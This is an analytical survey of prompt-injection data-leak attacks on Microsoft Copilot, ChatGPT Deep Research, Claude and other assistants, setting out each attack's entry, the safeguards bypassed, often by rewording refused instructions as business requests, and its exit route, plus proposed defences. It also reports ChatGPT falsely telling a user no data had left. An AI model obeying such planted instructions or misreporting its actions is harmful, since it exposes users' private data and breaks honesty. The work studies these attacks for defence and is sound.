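Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, some months after Aim reported it and after an incomplete attempt in April. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. On 11 June Microsoft disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its research.

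The record's one-sentence description gives the flaw's type as "AI command injection" but does not identify the safeguards that failed or what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the overlooked links and embedded images from outside content, and reported options that keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. If the repair consisted of measures like these, it closed Aim's route without changing the model. Microsoft's description of its defences, published in July 2025, fits this reading. It includes fixed rules that block "known data exfiltration methods", and EchoLeak used methods that nobody at Microsoft yet knew about. The same research team reported more leaks from Copilot in 2026.

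The 9.3 severity score reported in the press was Microsoft's own. The record that GCVE reproduces also includes a score of 7.5 from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database. That score would make the flaw "high" rather than "critical". Both organizations rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network, with no account and no action by the victim, and rated the loss of confidentiality at the highest level. Microsoft also judged that the damage reached beyond the faulty component, which CVSS calls a change of scope (unrelated to Aim's use of the word), and that the attacker could alter data to a small degree, but NIST's rating included neither. The scope rating depends on whether a user's mailbox counts as part of Copilot or as something separate that Copilot can open. Neither organization published its reasoning.

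Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the issue before customers were affected. It also said in its security notice that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia writes only that his team at Aim knew of no affected customers, and he relies on Microsoft for any stronger claim.

Microsoft's statement may deserve more weight than the usual "no evidence of exploitation". In EchoLeak's final version, unlike an ordinary image leak, the request passed through a Microsoft service with the stolen data in its address, so Microsoft could have searched its records for such requests. It hasn't said whether it did, how far back its records went, or whether it also looked for the one-click version, which would have left no such trace. The statement is plausible, but nobody outside the company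 can check it.

### What Aim showed and what it claimed

Aim showed that one email from outside a company could make Copilot leak data from an employee's context without the employee clicking anything, even with the classifier, link filter, browser policy and citations in place. Microsoft's CVE and fixes support this finding. Like most demonstrations, Aim's did not include a success rate.

Gruss told Goldman that he and his colleagues had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot to develop the attack. That much work puts it out of reach of a casual criminal, but the work was needed only once. Every customer used the same service, so the attack email would have needed little change from one victim to the next.

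Ravia overstates EchoLeak's novelty by calling it both the first known zero-click AI vulnerability and "the first practical attack" on a language-model application that adversaries could weaponise. Rehberger's Bing Chat leak of 2023 loaded its image with no click. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* records that in the same year he got past a Content Security Policy in much the way Aim did. Google's chatbot had just gained access to users' email and documents, and Rehberger planted his instructions in a shared Google document. Google's policy blocked images from his server but allowed a wide range of Google's own addresses. One of them hosted a service that runs small programs written by users, so he wrote one that logged whatever reached it. Google confirmed a fix a month after his report. The policy hadn't changed and images still loaded, so Rehberger supposed that Google had begun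 filtering what went into the image addresses.

Researchers had demonstrated leaks from Copilot before EchoLeak. Rehberger's 2024 leak began with an email and needed one click. According to Embrace the Red, Microsoft first closed his report on one component, hiding data in invisible characters, as low severity, and reopened it after he demonstrated the whole chain. At the DEF CON security conference that year, the researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated a leak that began when a user asked Copilot to summarise an email containing hidden text, as Willison noted at the time.

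Later in his report, Ravia makes a narrower claim that holds up better, that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at the malicious text or tightly limited what could be stolen. This is true of Bing Chat and Bard, where the user had opened the page or document, and of Bargury's demonstration. Slack AI did retrieve a stranger's message without being asked to, but the attacker needed an account in the workspace and the victim had to click. EchoLeak was the only one of these leaks in which the attacker was an outside sender, the user was asking about something else, and no click was needed.

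Reddy and Gujral put "first real-world" in their title and describe earlier prompt injection as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak had no confirmed breach either, and although it took place on a real product, so did its predecessors. Ravia's summary also says the attack caused the "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. In security, compromising integrity means gaining the power to alter data, but this attack copied data. Microsoft rated the effect on integrity "low" and NIST rated it "none".

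### The proposed remedies

Reddy and Gujral devote much of their paper to how Microsoft might have prevented the leak. A table lists eight measures and marks where each would succeed or fail across six steps of the attack. They write that the marks reflect "our tests", but they call the table theoretical in its caption and say elsewhere that they ran no experiments. The marks are best read as their considered judgement.

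They first propose separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt. In their example, the software wraps outside content in a special tag, and the model has a standing instruction not to obey anything inside it. They call this a hard separation and say it could have blocked EchoLeak. It probably would have made the attack harder, and Microsoft uses a similar technique called Spotlighting. But the tag is only another label, of the kind Ye and colleagues saw models disregard, and Aim's email read much like a user's request. The proposal to have a second language model check inputs and outputs has the same weakness, since that model also reads the attacker's words.

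Removing web addresses from outside email before the model reads it is more robust, because the planted text then contains no address to send data to. But an attacker can disguise what a filter is looking for, as Reddy and Gujral acknowledge for other kinds of content.

Most of the measures they expect to stop the final, automatic step restrict the routes by which data can leave. They recommend a strict Content Security Policy that permits only the company's own addresses and contains no wildcards. Removing wildcards would have shortened Microsoft's list, but it might not have been enough, because the Teams service belonged to Microsoft and would have passed any test based on ownership. Microsoft needed to check whether each permitted service would forward requests elsewhere, and to repeat the check whenever one of those services changed.

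Their signed media proxy deals with this more directly. The company's own server fetches every picture, and it accepts only addresses that have a valid signature and haven't expired. A model can write any address, but it can't forge a signature. The protection depends on what the company signs, though. If its software automatically signed every picture address in an answer, it would sign the attacker's too.

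Asking the user to approve anything that involves outside content is rated highest in the table. But it has the same weakness as Anthropic's "Show Image" button, and Aim's researchers could presumably have made their request look like part of the task.

The most effective proposal also restricts Copilot the most. Copilot would sort the material it can retrieve by source, answer from internal sources by default, and include outside email only when the user asked for it. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under this rule, but their table lists the measure as not stopping the zero-click leak. The text is surely right, because instructions in an email that never enters the context can't reach the model, even if the later safeguards fail.

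The rule makes office work harder, because much of that work consists of comparing what a customer wrote with the company's files. An assistant that cannot use both together will annoy people, and they will routinely ask it to include outside email. The rule also depends on the software tracking where text came from. If an employee forwards a stranger's message or saves its attachment to a shared folder, a simple version of the rule will treat the text as internal.

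Gruss gave Goldman a similar explanation. He thinks the basic flaw is handling trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process", and that a lasting fix requires redesigning either the models or the applications around them. Microsoft's less ambitious advice to developers is to assume that some planted instructions will succeed and to combine defences that work most of the time with fixed rules.

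Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a preview setting that comes close to the provenance rule. Available in July 2026, it lets an administrator stop Copilot from processing email from outside the organisation. The site calls it a sensible addition with a few rough edges. The setting came more than a year after the EchoLeak fix and is off by default, so Copilot can still use outside email in its answers unless an administrator turns the setting on.

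## Later leaks in Microsoft Copilot, 2026

When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, it closed one route by which data could leak from one product. By the end of 2026, two security companies had found several more leaks in assistants called Copilot, and Microsoft had patched those too. These findings are a little like repeated trials on one vendor's assistants after a well-publicised failure, though nobody planned them as an experiment.

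Microsoft uses the name Copilot for more than one product. Copilot Personal is the consumer assistant for private accounts, and Microsoft 365 Copilot is the business assistant that EchoLeak affected. The first leak of 2026, Reprompt, affected only Copilot Personal, so it isn't evidence that the EchoLeak repair failed. SearchLeak and ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Reprompt in Copilot Personal

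Many AI chat sites accept a question as part of a link. When someone opens the link, the site puts the question in the chat box and submits it. *Reprompt* (2026), by Varonis, which sells data-security software, explains how an attacker could use this feature to give Copilot instructions. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site, and Copilot starts acting on the attacker's text in the victim's signed-in session. Varonis notes that Tenable had already written about the same feature in ChatGPT, and LayerX Security about it in Perplexity, an AI search service.

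Reprompt's planted instruction was unusual because Microsoft's software submitted it as the user's own message, so nothing in the input showed that someone else had written it. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the model received a stranger's email as retrieved content and wrongly acted on it as a request. Training a model to rank user text above fetched text would not help against Reprompt and might make the problem worse. The software that opens the link has to deal with it, either by waiting for the user to press a button before submitting the text or by telling the model that the text came from outside. Varonis recommends that vendors treat prompts in links as untrusted at every step.

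To get data out, the instructions could have Copilot fetch a page on an outsider's site, with personal data in the page's address. Copilot had two safeguards against this. The first was that it usually would not fetch an address just because a prompt told it to, without a valid reason. Varonis got around this by making the request look like a small puzzle that the user wanted help with.

Copilot could also remove sensitive data from a web address before fetching it, but this safeguard covered only the first request. When Varonis tested it with a secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but let it through on a second request for the same address. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the safeguard to keep Copilot fast.

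These two safeguards failed for different reasons, and the check on outgoing data is much easier to repair. It worked when it ran, so Microsoft could improve it a great deal by running it every time. It would still have to recognise disguised data, a problem OpenAI's link check had with short pieces of data in image addresses. The demand for a valid reason is weaker because the outsider writes the reason, and Copilot could only judge whether it sounded plausible. An outsider can keep trying different reasons until Copilot accepts one.

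Once Copilot had fetched the first page, each reply from the outsider's server contained a further instruction, which Copilot carried out in its next request. This second half of the attack is ordinary indirect prompt injection, since Copilot was obeying text on a web page. Because the later instructions came from the server, the original link showed very little about what the outsider would take. Varonis argues that monitoring software on the victim's computer would have missed the theft for the same reason. The exchange also continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab.

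Varonis says there was no limit on the amount or type of data an outsider could extract this way. Its written example collects only the user's name, local time and location, then whatever Copilot has learnt about the user, then a summary of the last conversation. Varonis also suggests asking about the files the user opened that day, but the example doesn't include this step, and an assistant can leak only data it can access. For people who ask a chatbot about their health or marriage, leaking the last conversation could be harmful enough.

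Varonis calls Reprompt "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because the victim never had to ask Copilot anything. But the victim did have to follow a link to a Microsoft site, whereas EchoLeak depended on the victim using Copilot for ordinary work. Someone who uses Copilot all day but is wary of links is more exposed to an attack like EchoLeak, and someone who rarely uses it but stays signed in is more exposed to one like Reprompt. Whether an attack is "zero-click" is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is to succeed.

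Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025, according to The Next Web, and patched it in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis writes only that Microsoft confirmed the patch. Microsoft may have extended the check to later requests, restricted what a link could submit, or both. The difference matters because another Copilot leak soon involved prompts in links.

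Varonis also advises users to click only on links from trusted sources and to read a pre-filled prompt before running it. Neither precaution would have helped much here, because the link led to Microsoft and the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

### SearchLeak in the business product

In June 2026, Varonis reported a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that began the same way. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws in Enterprise Search, the part of the assistant that searches an organisation's material. If a user clicked one link, an outsider could have stolen email messages, meeting details, private files and one-time codes for signing in to other services. The link was on a microsoft.com address, so The Next Web thought phishing filters would probably have let it through.

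The second flaw was a race condition, an error in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. Copilot sends its answer to the browser in pieces, as the model writes it. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, which summarises a report by the news site Bleeping Computer, explains that an image in the answer became active during this stage, before the software that should have made the answer safe had dealt with it. Cleaning the answer afterwards could not prevent the leak, because the browser's request for the image already contained the data.

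In EchoLeak, Microsoft's filter missed a link because it recognised fewer forms of link than the chat window did. In SearchLeak, the browser acted on part of an answer before it had been checked. Microsoft's rules about what an answer could contain were sensible in both cases, but they were not applied to everything the browser acted on. It would be safer to check each piece of an answer before the browser receives it, or to load no images until the whole answer has been checked. Either change would make answers a little slower or plainer, so a product team might resist it.

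The third flaw got the request past the Content Security Policy, which blocked the browser from loading an image from the outsider's server but let it contact Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches the picture from whatever address it receives. So the browser sent Bing an address on the outsider's server with the stolen data in it, and Bing contacted that server. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, because an outsider causes somebody else's server to make a request. Reddy and Gujral had described a Microsoft Teams service relaying the request in the same way in EchoLeak.

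SearchLeak could probably expose more data than EchoLeak. The EchoLeak email could leak only what was already in Copilot's context, which depended on the victim's question. With SearchLeak, the attacker could use the link to choose what Copilot searched for, and so target a particular kind of email or document. Unlike EchoLeak, though, SearchLeak required the victim to click.

Microsoft issued the CVE number on 4 June and rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web. Customers had nothing to install. The attack needed all three flaws, so repairing any one would have stopped it. Neither SC Media nor The Next Web reports which Microsoft repaired. If it repaired only one, attackers could still use the other two in a new chain. By then Varonis had also reported a separate set of flaws in the consumer Copilot, called CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually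 asking it questions* says that attack could also start from a prompt in a link.

### ReLeak and the refused instruction

The researchers who found EchoLeak, by then working as Cato AI Labs, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three zero-click ways to steal data from it. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email from an outsider, and took effect when the employee gave Copilot an ordinary task involving the email.

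Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Cato's team had AI agents write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. For EchoLeak, Aim's team had spent about three months reverse engineering the product. It isn't clear how long the agents took, but Cato sent Microsoft all three reports between 29 July and 20 August, according to *ReLeak*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. If software can do much of the searching, criminals and security companies alike no longer need a specialist team and three months to find an attack like EchoLeak.

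TechRadar quotes Cato as saying that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed the same kind of request when the email presented it as a business requirement. Punto Informatico also reports that Copilot did not carry out direct commands but followed instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

Ravia's report on EchoLeak mentioned no refusals, so this is some of the better evidence from a live product that Copilot had learnt to resist planted instructions, at least blunt ones. It is also evidence that this resistance did little to stop an attacker willing to rephrase. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation of why models do well on familiar attacks and badly on reworded ones. A model that tracked who was speaking would have refused both versions, because both came from the same stranger in the same email.

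It isn't certain that the model itself refused, since Microsoft's injection classifier, XPIA, may have intervened first. Infosecurity Magazine reports only that XPIA failed to prevent the attacks. Either way, the safeguard depended on wording that the outsider chose. The consumer Copilot had a similar weakness in Reprompt, when it required a good reason to fetch a page.

A business requirement is a good disguise for a planted instruction because employees receive genuine requirements from people outside the company, such as auditors who need a list of invoices by Friday. Copilot could safely tell the employee about such a request, but in ReLeak it went further and carried it out.

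### Three ways out

ReLeak's three exits did not depend on each other, and an attacker needed only one.

The first was the familiar Markdown image. As in EchoLeak, a Microsoft service passed the browser's request on to the outsider's server. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico both say this service was Bing, while TechRadar says it was Teams. Bing seems more likely, since two accounts agree on it. Teams was the relay in EchoLeak, which most articles on ReLeak also mention, so a writer summarising both attacks could easily have swapped them.

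If Cato's attack also used Bing as its relay, the timing is awkward for Microsoft, because Varonis had published SearchLeak, which relied on Bing, on 15 June, and Cato began reporting its own flaws on 29 July. Microsoft may have fixed SearchLeak by repairing the timing of the answer or the handling of the link, and left Bing as it was. That would be a choice to repair one flaw and leave a related one. Or Microsoft may have restricted the image search, and Cato found another Bing feature that fetched pictures. That would mean Microsoft had not checked the rest of a service it already knew to be a problem.

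The second exit used the documents that Copilot can create for its user. The planted instructions made Copilot write a web address containing confidential data into a document. When Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's background software processed it and fetched the address, which delivered the data. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

The Content Security Policy does not apply to this leak because no browser takes part. The employee does not have to open the file. According to Punto Informatico, the fetch could happen after the chat had ended, so closing Copilot when an answer looked strange would not have stopped it. Cleaning the answer on the screen would not have helped either, because the address was in the document.

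The third way for data to get out was the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the damage they can do. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways around the block and had a program send data directly to an outside server.

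This is the most ordinary software flaw of the three. David C and others recommend a network block because it is a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Such limits are still worth using after this failure, since Microsoft can find the gap, close it and test the fix. But the failure is a reason not to rely on a vendor's description of a limit that nobody outside the company has tried to break.

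According to Cato's timeline, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, Microsoft patched the sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The other two routes stayed open for almost two months after the first patch, which would have done little to stop an attacker who knew all three. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the three routes could have been combined in a larger attack, but Cato did not demonstrate that. Cato knew of no affected customers.

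### The cases side by side

The table puts the 2026 cases next to EchoLeak. "None" in the click column still assumes that the victim uses Copilot for something.

| Case and product | Entry | Safeguard passed | Exit | Click | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, business | Email from outside | Injection classifier, link filter, Content Security Policy | Image, relayed by a Teams service | None | May 2025 |
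| Reprompt, Personal | Prompt in a link | Check on outgoing data, which covered only the first request | Web pages that Copilot fetched | One | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, business | Prompt in a link | Cleaning of the answer, which came too late; Content Security Policy | Image, relayed by Bing | One | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak images, business | Email from outside | Injection classifier and, it seems, Content Security Policy | Image, relayed by Bing (Teams in one account) | None | November 2026 |
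| ReLeak documents, business | Email from outside | Injection classifier | Address in a generated file, fetched by background software | None | November 2026 |
| ReLeak sandbox, business | Email from outside | Injection classifier, network block | Program sending data directly | None | September 2026 |

### Services that fetch for strangers

In four of the six rows, the last step was a Microsoft service fetching an address that an outsider had designed. The pattern is older than EchoLeak and isn't confined to Microsoft. Rehberger got data out of Google Bard through one of Google's own services in 2023, and the CamoLeak researcher used GitHub's infrastructure in 2025.

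The services appeared to be working normally. Image search has to fetch images, and software that prepares documents for viewing may have to fetch what they link to. The services' designers probably worried about attackers using them to reach a company's internal network, so an address on the public internet would have looked harmless. The danger arose when a model that could read private mail also began writing the addresses these services fetched.

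Blocking Bing or Teams by name therefore closes one relay at a time, and an office suite with this many connected services gives attackers plenty of others to try. A more general fix would be for software to check where an address came from, and to fetch it automatically only if the model had copied it unchanged from existing material rather than composed it. Reddy and Gujral's signed media proxy is one version of this for images. The document software would have to apply the rule too, so a generated file would need a mark showing that Copilot had written it.

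Even that would not have covered everything in the table. In Reprompt, Copilot itself fetched the pages, which is one of its normal functions. In the ReLeak sandbox, the data left without a relay. A copied address can also leak a little information if an outsider supplies a hundred addresses and the model's choice among them depends on something private, but this is slow and far less useful for stealing data than putting a whole summary into an address.

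### A list of successes

Cato concluded from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Its researchers also wrote that as Copilot gains more ways to act, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out." The second claim is well supported, at least for Copilot, because two of ReLeak's ways of getting data out used Copilot's ability to produce files and run code, and EchoLeak used neither.

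The first remark is harder to judge. The 2026 cases show that Microsoft's repairs up to that point had not removed the general problem, but they don't show whether leaking data from Copilot became easier or harder. Judging that would require a count of failed attempts, which neither the Varonis report on Reprompt nor Infosecurity Magazine's account of ReLeak gives. A hundred failures for each success would suggest that Copilot usually blocks such attacks, while only two or three would suggest that it offers little protection.

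Readers can't infer much from the dates either. A flaw's publication date depends on when researchers looked, when Microsoft patched it, and when the security company's blog post was ready, and any of these flaws might have existed for a year beforehand. More leaks in 2026 could mean that Copilot got worse, that it gained features, or that more people were looking with better tools. Varonis and Cato both sell protection against this kind of attack and gain publicity from finding it, so they had good reason to keep looking until something worked. Their findings are real, since Microsoft patched the flaws, but nobody was going to publish a report about a month in which every attack failed.

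Microsoft also changed the safeguards and expanded the product between May 2025 and November 2026. Of the five later leaks in the table, two began with a link and three with an email. No published comparison tests successive versions against the same set of attacks. It would have been useful to know, for example, how Copilot handled the original EchoLeak email in the summer of 2026, and how many rewordings it took for Copilot to accept a refused command as a business requirement.

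Cato could probably answer the second question, because software agents that generate and test prompts usually log every attempt, including the ones Copilot refused.

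## Leaks through connected accounts and tools

Most of vendors' defences against image leaks, such as a Content Security Policy or a ban on pictures, act on the chat window. They don't help when the assistant uses its vendor's servers to open a web page, runs a program in its vendor's cloud, or writes to a calendar that other people can read. Since 2025, researchers have used each of these routes to get data out of assistants made by companies other than Microsoft.

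### ShadowLeak and Deep Research

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. It spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and documents, choosing its own next steps, and then writes a report. Software that works this way is usually called an agent. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail and other accounts so that its reports also draw on their own messages. With Gmail connected and web browsing switched on, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for a leak.

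Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a leak that the security company produced using Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's email and open web pages. In the researchers' scenario, the inbox held two emails. One contained an employee's name and home address. The other, from the attacker, read like a follow-up about a company restructuring and told the reader's assistant to look the employee up on an outside website. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee, the agent read both messages and opened a page on the attacker's site, with the name and address encoded in the link. It didn't ask the user first, and nothing on the screen showed that it had happened.

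Radware also published its failed attempts, so ShadowLeak is better evidence of how well models resist planted instructions than most of the Copilot cases. An email that openly told the agent to send personal data to an outside address did not work, and neither did versions that presented the transfer as the user's request. When the researchers supplied a suspicious address, the agent searched the web for it instead of opening it. They made progress only after learning which of its tools could open a page directly. Even then, some requests failed, and others reached the attacker's site without the personal data. The model displayed part of its reasoning as it worked, which helped the researchers see why attempts failed.

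Encoding the data removed the last obstacle. The agent would not put a readable name and address into a link, but it encoded them when the email described this as a way to protect them. Radware believes that a check beneath the model then let the encoded data through because it looked like a harmless string. This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers could observe the check only from outside. They had to do a good deal of work to get past the model's refusals, but as in ReLeak, they succeeded by changing the wording.

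Radware reports that the final email worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. In its example, the user's request also helped the attacker, because telling the agent to "read and check every source" that might help with the new employee gave it a reason to open an outside page. A request for only a list of the day's senders might not have set off the leak.

OpenAI's link check restricted where ChatGPT could send requests when it displayed a picture. Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages the agent opened, so an attacker could have used any website. OpenAI now also applies the check to searches and page visits in Deep Research. If a request would send out information from the conversation, the software either blocks it or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

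Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware's advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), calls it the first zero-click leak in ChatGPT to send data out from OpenAI's servers. This claim is narrow, because Rehberger had sent a summary of a user's email out through a ChatGPT plugin in 2023, also without loading an image in the browser. His attack started from a web page that ChatGPT had fetched, whereas ShadowLeak started from an email that any stranger could send.

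### A choice of links still carries information

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the assistant would open links only exactly as it received them, and refused to add anything even when told to. This is a good rule because a program can enforce it by comparing two addresses, without anyone having to judge whether an address contains private data.

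Radware's next attack stayed within the rule because ChatGPT never altered a link. The attacker's email contained 37 complete links, one for each letter of the alphabet, one for each digit and one for a space. Its instructions made ChatGPT find a piece of private data and spell it out by opening the matching links one after another. The attacker learnt the data from the order in which ChatGPT opened the links.

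The number of links limits how much each request can reveal. A choice among N links conveys at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so 37 links allow at most about 5.2 bits per request. A ten-letter name takes ten requests and conveys at most 52 bits. A sixteen-digit card number takes sixteen requests at about 3.3 bits each, because it uses only the ten digit links. An email of 3,000 characters would take 3,000 requests, which is hardly practical.

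The leak speeds up only slowly as the attacker adds links. With 1,369 links, one for every pair of characters, each request would leak about 10.4 bits, and the attacker would need half as many requests as with one link per character. Even a single link leaks one bit per request, because ChatGPT either opens it or doesn't. OpenAI's rule cut the leak from a whole encoded message per request to about one character, which is still enough to steal a password over several requests.

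Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware used a separate set of links for each position in the text. A ten-character block needed 360 links for letters and digits alone.

The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Another version began with a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT, and a third, covered in a later section, used the assistant's memory to make the leak recur. Radware also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same message to each of them. Ten addresses of twenty characters each would take about two hundred requests, so an attack that spread this way would be fairly easy for OpenAI to notice if it was monitoring for such activity.

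Unlike most demonstrations, ZombieAgent has been independently confirmed. Bugcrowd, which receives security reports on OpenAI's behalf, reproduced the attack on 30 September 2025, four days after Radware first reported it. OpenAI took another eleven weeks to fix the vulnerability.

Since the fix, according to CCStartup (2026), ChatGPT will not open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets if a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations has already found it. This reasoning is sound for the contents of an address, but the model's choice among several public addresses could still reveal information.

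Rehberger described using one link per letter in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges in a technical paper that this is still possible, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. An attacker now needs a site with about 36 pages in the index, which a larger blog probably already has. Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT could also refuse to open the same address twice in a session, or reuse a stored copy for a few minutes. Either would hinder an attacker who has only one page per letter. Radware's numbered links wouldn't need to repeat, so these limits would only raise the number of indexed pages an attacker using them needs from a few dozen to a few hundred, which still seems worthwhile.

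Anthropic had the same problem with a similar rule. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had entered or that had come from a search or an earlier page. Willison tried it in September 2025 and concluded that nobody could use it to take data out, because Claude could not open an address it had made up. In July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a way. Paul's website instructed Claude to follow links on pages arranged by letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by doing so. The site showed these instructions only to Claude's page-fetching software, so a person checking the site would have had trouble spotting them.

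The attack worked only if the victim gave Claude the site's address or asked something that led Claude's search to it. Anthropic, which said it had already found the flaw itself, stopped Claude from following links inside the pages it fetches. This makes Claude worse at browsing, which relies heavily on following links. Claude can still choose among search results, but an outsider has much less control over those than over the links on a page.

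### Reports that had brought no fix

PromptArmor found that data could leave Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's project-tracking and document software, by a route like ShadowLeak's. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a victim who uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some project tickets. While doing so, Rovo sent tickets and internal documents to the attacker's website. The leak worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian opened a case, then sent nothing further for more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

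Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that xAI's assistant Grok could leak a user's chat data when asked to summarise a web page. The security company says it reported the flaw in June and that the flaw was still reproducible on 19 August.

HuggingChat, a chat app from the AI company Hugging Face, had an image leak, the older kind of flaw. The victim had to upload a private document, add the attacker's web page to the same chat, and ask about the page. According to PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, the researchers reported the flaw on 1 December 2025 and published after getting no reply. They recommended a strict Content Security Policy.

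### Name lookups from ChatGPT's sandbox

ChatGPT, like Copilot, runs the programs it writes in a sandbox, which OpenAI says cannot make direct outgoing requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox did block ordinary connections but still allowed domain name lookups.

To find a website's numerical address, a computer sends a request containing the website's name. Other servers forward the request until it reaches the server responsible for that name. Whoever chooses the name can write data into it, and the domain's owner receives that data with the request. Security engineers call this DNS tunnelling, after the Domain Name System, which handles these lookups.

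This attack required more from victims than ShadowLeak did. They had to either paste in someone else's prompt, perhaps from a website that promised better results or free premium features, or use a custom GPT that the attacker had configured. Once a victim pasted the prompt, every new message in the chat could leak. Neither method is strictly a planted instruction, but people who copy a prompt to get better answers don't expect it to send their messages to a stranger.

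To demonstrate this, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded lab results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The attacker's server received the name and the model's medical assessment. The lookups bypassed two protections. OpenAI doesn't give the makers of custom GPTs access to users' conversations, and when a GPT openly sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT shows the user what will be sent and where, and asks for approval.

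The user then asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere. ChatGPT replied that it had not, and that the file was only in a secure internal location. This was false, and the user had no obvious way to check it. Check Point Research's explanation is that the model treated the sandbox as unable to send anything out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. The researchers didn't inspect the model, so they can't rule out other explanations, such as ChatGPT repeating what it had learnt about the sandbox.

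The attackers in ShadowLeak had to persuade the model not to refuse, but if Check Point Research is right, the model here had no reason to refuse. Better training against planted instructions might have helped ChatGPT recognize the pasted prompt as suspicious, but the reliable fix was to close the lookup route, which only the sandbox's operator could do.

The researchers could also send commands back in the replies to the lookups and run them in the sandbox. These commands never passed through the model, so its safety training did not apply to them.

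OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem internally and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the problem. As in ReLeak, outsiders had found a way out of a sandbox that the vendor described as closed.

### Anthropic's own service as an exit

Claude's sandbox, by contrast, had some network access by design. Anthropic limited it to a short list of sites, mostly software download sites for programmers, but the list also included Anthropic's own service for developers. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger used this in October 2025. A user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained planted instructions. Following them, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation and sent it through Anthropic's service into the attacker's account.

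The sandbox checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Any list of permitted sites has this weakness if strangers can have accounts on one of them. Willison describes a similar flaw in Superhuman, an email assistant that allowed images from a Google address. Anyone can create a Google Form at that address, and the form would store data sent in an image request. He also notes that the default list for Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public service that anyone could use to collect incoming data.

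This route could also carry far more data than a link. According to the documentation Rehberger consulted, one file could be up to 30 megabytes, or 240 million bits. At 5.2 bits per request, ZombieAgent would need about 46 million requests to send that much.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused for a long time, apparently because part of the planted text looked suspicious. He got it to work again by making the request look more ordinary.

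In *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, Luz (2026), who works for the security company Oasis, describes the same exit and several safeguards that stopped his other attempts. The sandbox blocked connections to sites that weren't on its allowed list. Claude declined to fetch suspicious-looking addresses, and its fetching tool wasn't available at the start of a conversation, when Luz's instructions arrived. He also thought of having Claude submit the stolen text as a prompt under the attacker's account, but Anthropic doesn't let account holders read back such prompts, a privacy rule that happened to block this leak. Claude went along with the remaining route once Luz disguised the request as a harmless exercise.

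In Luz's attack, the victim had to follow a link that opened Claude with a question already in the text box, and then press Enter. The box showed only an innocent question, and the hidden part of the prompt appeared in the chat only after the victim had sent it. In Reprompt, Copilot submitted this kind of prompt as soon as the page loaded. Requiring users to press Enter is a better design, but only if they can see everything they are about to send. Luz also showed that a redirect flaw on Anthropic's site let an attacker deliver the link through a Google advertisement displaying Claude's real web address.

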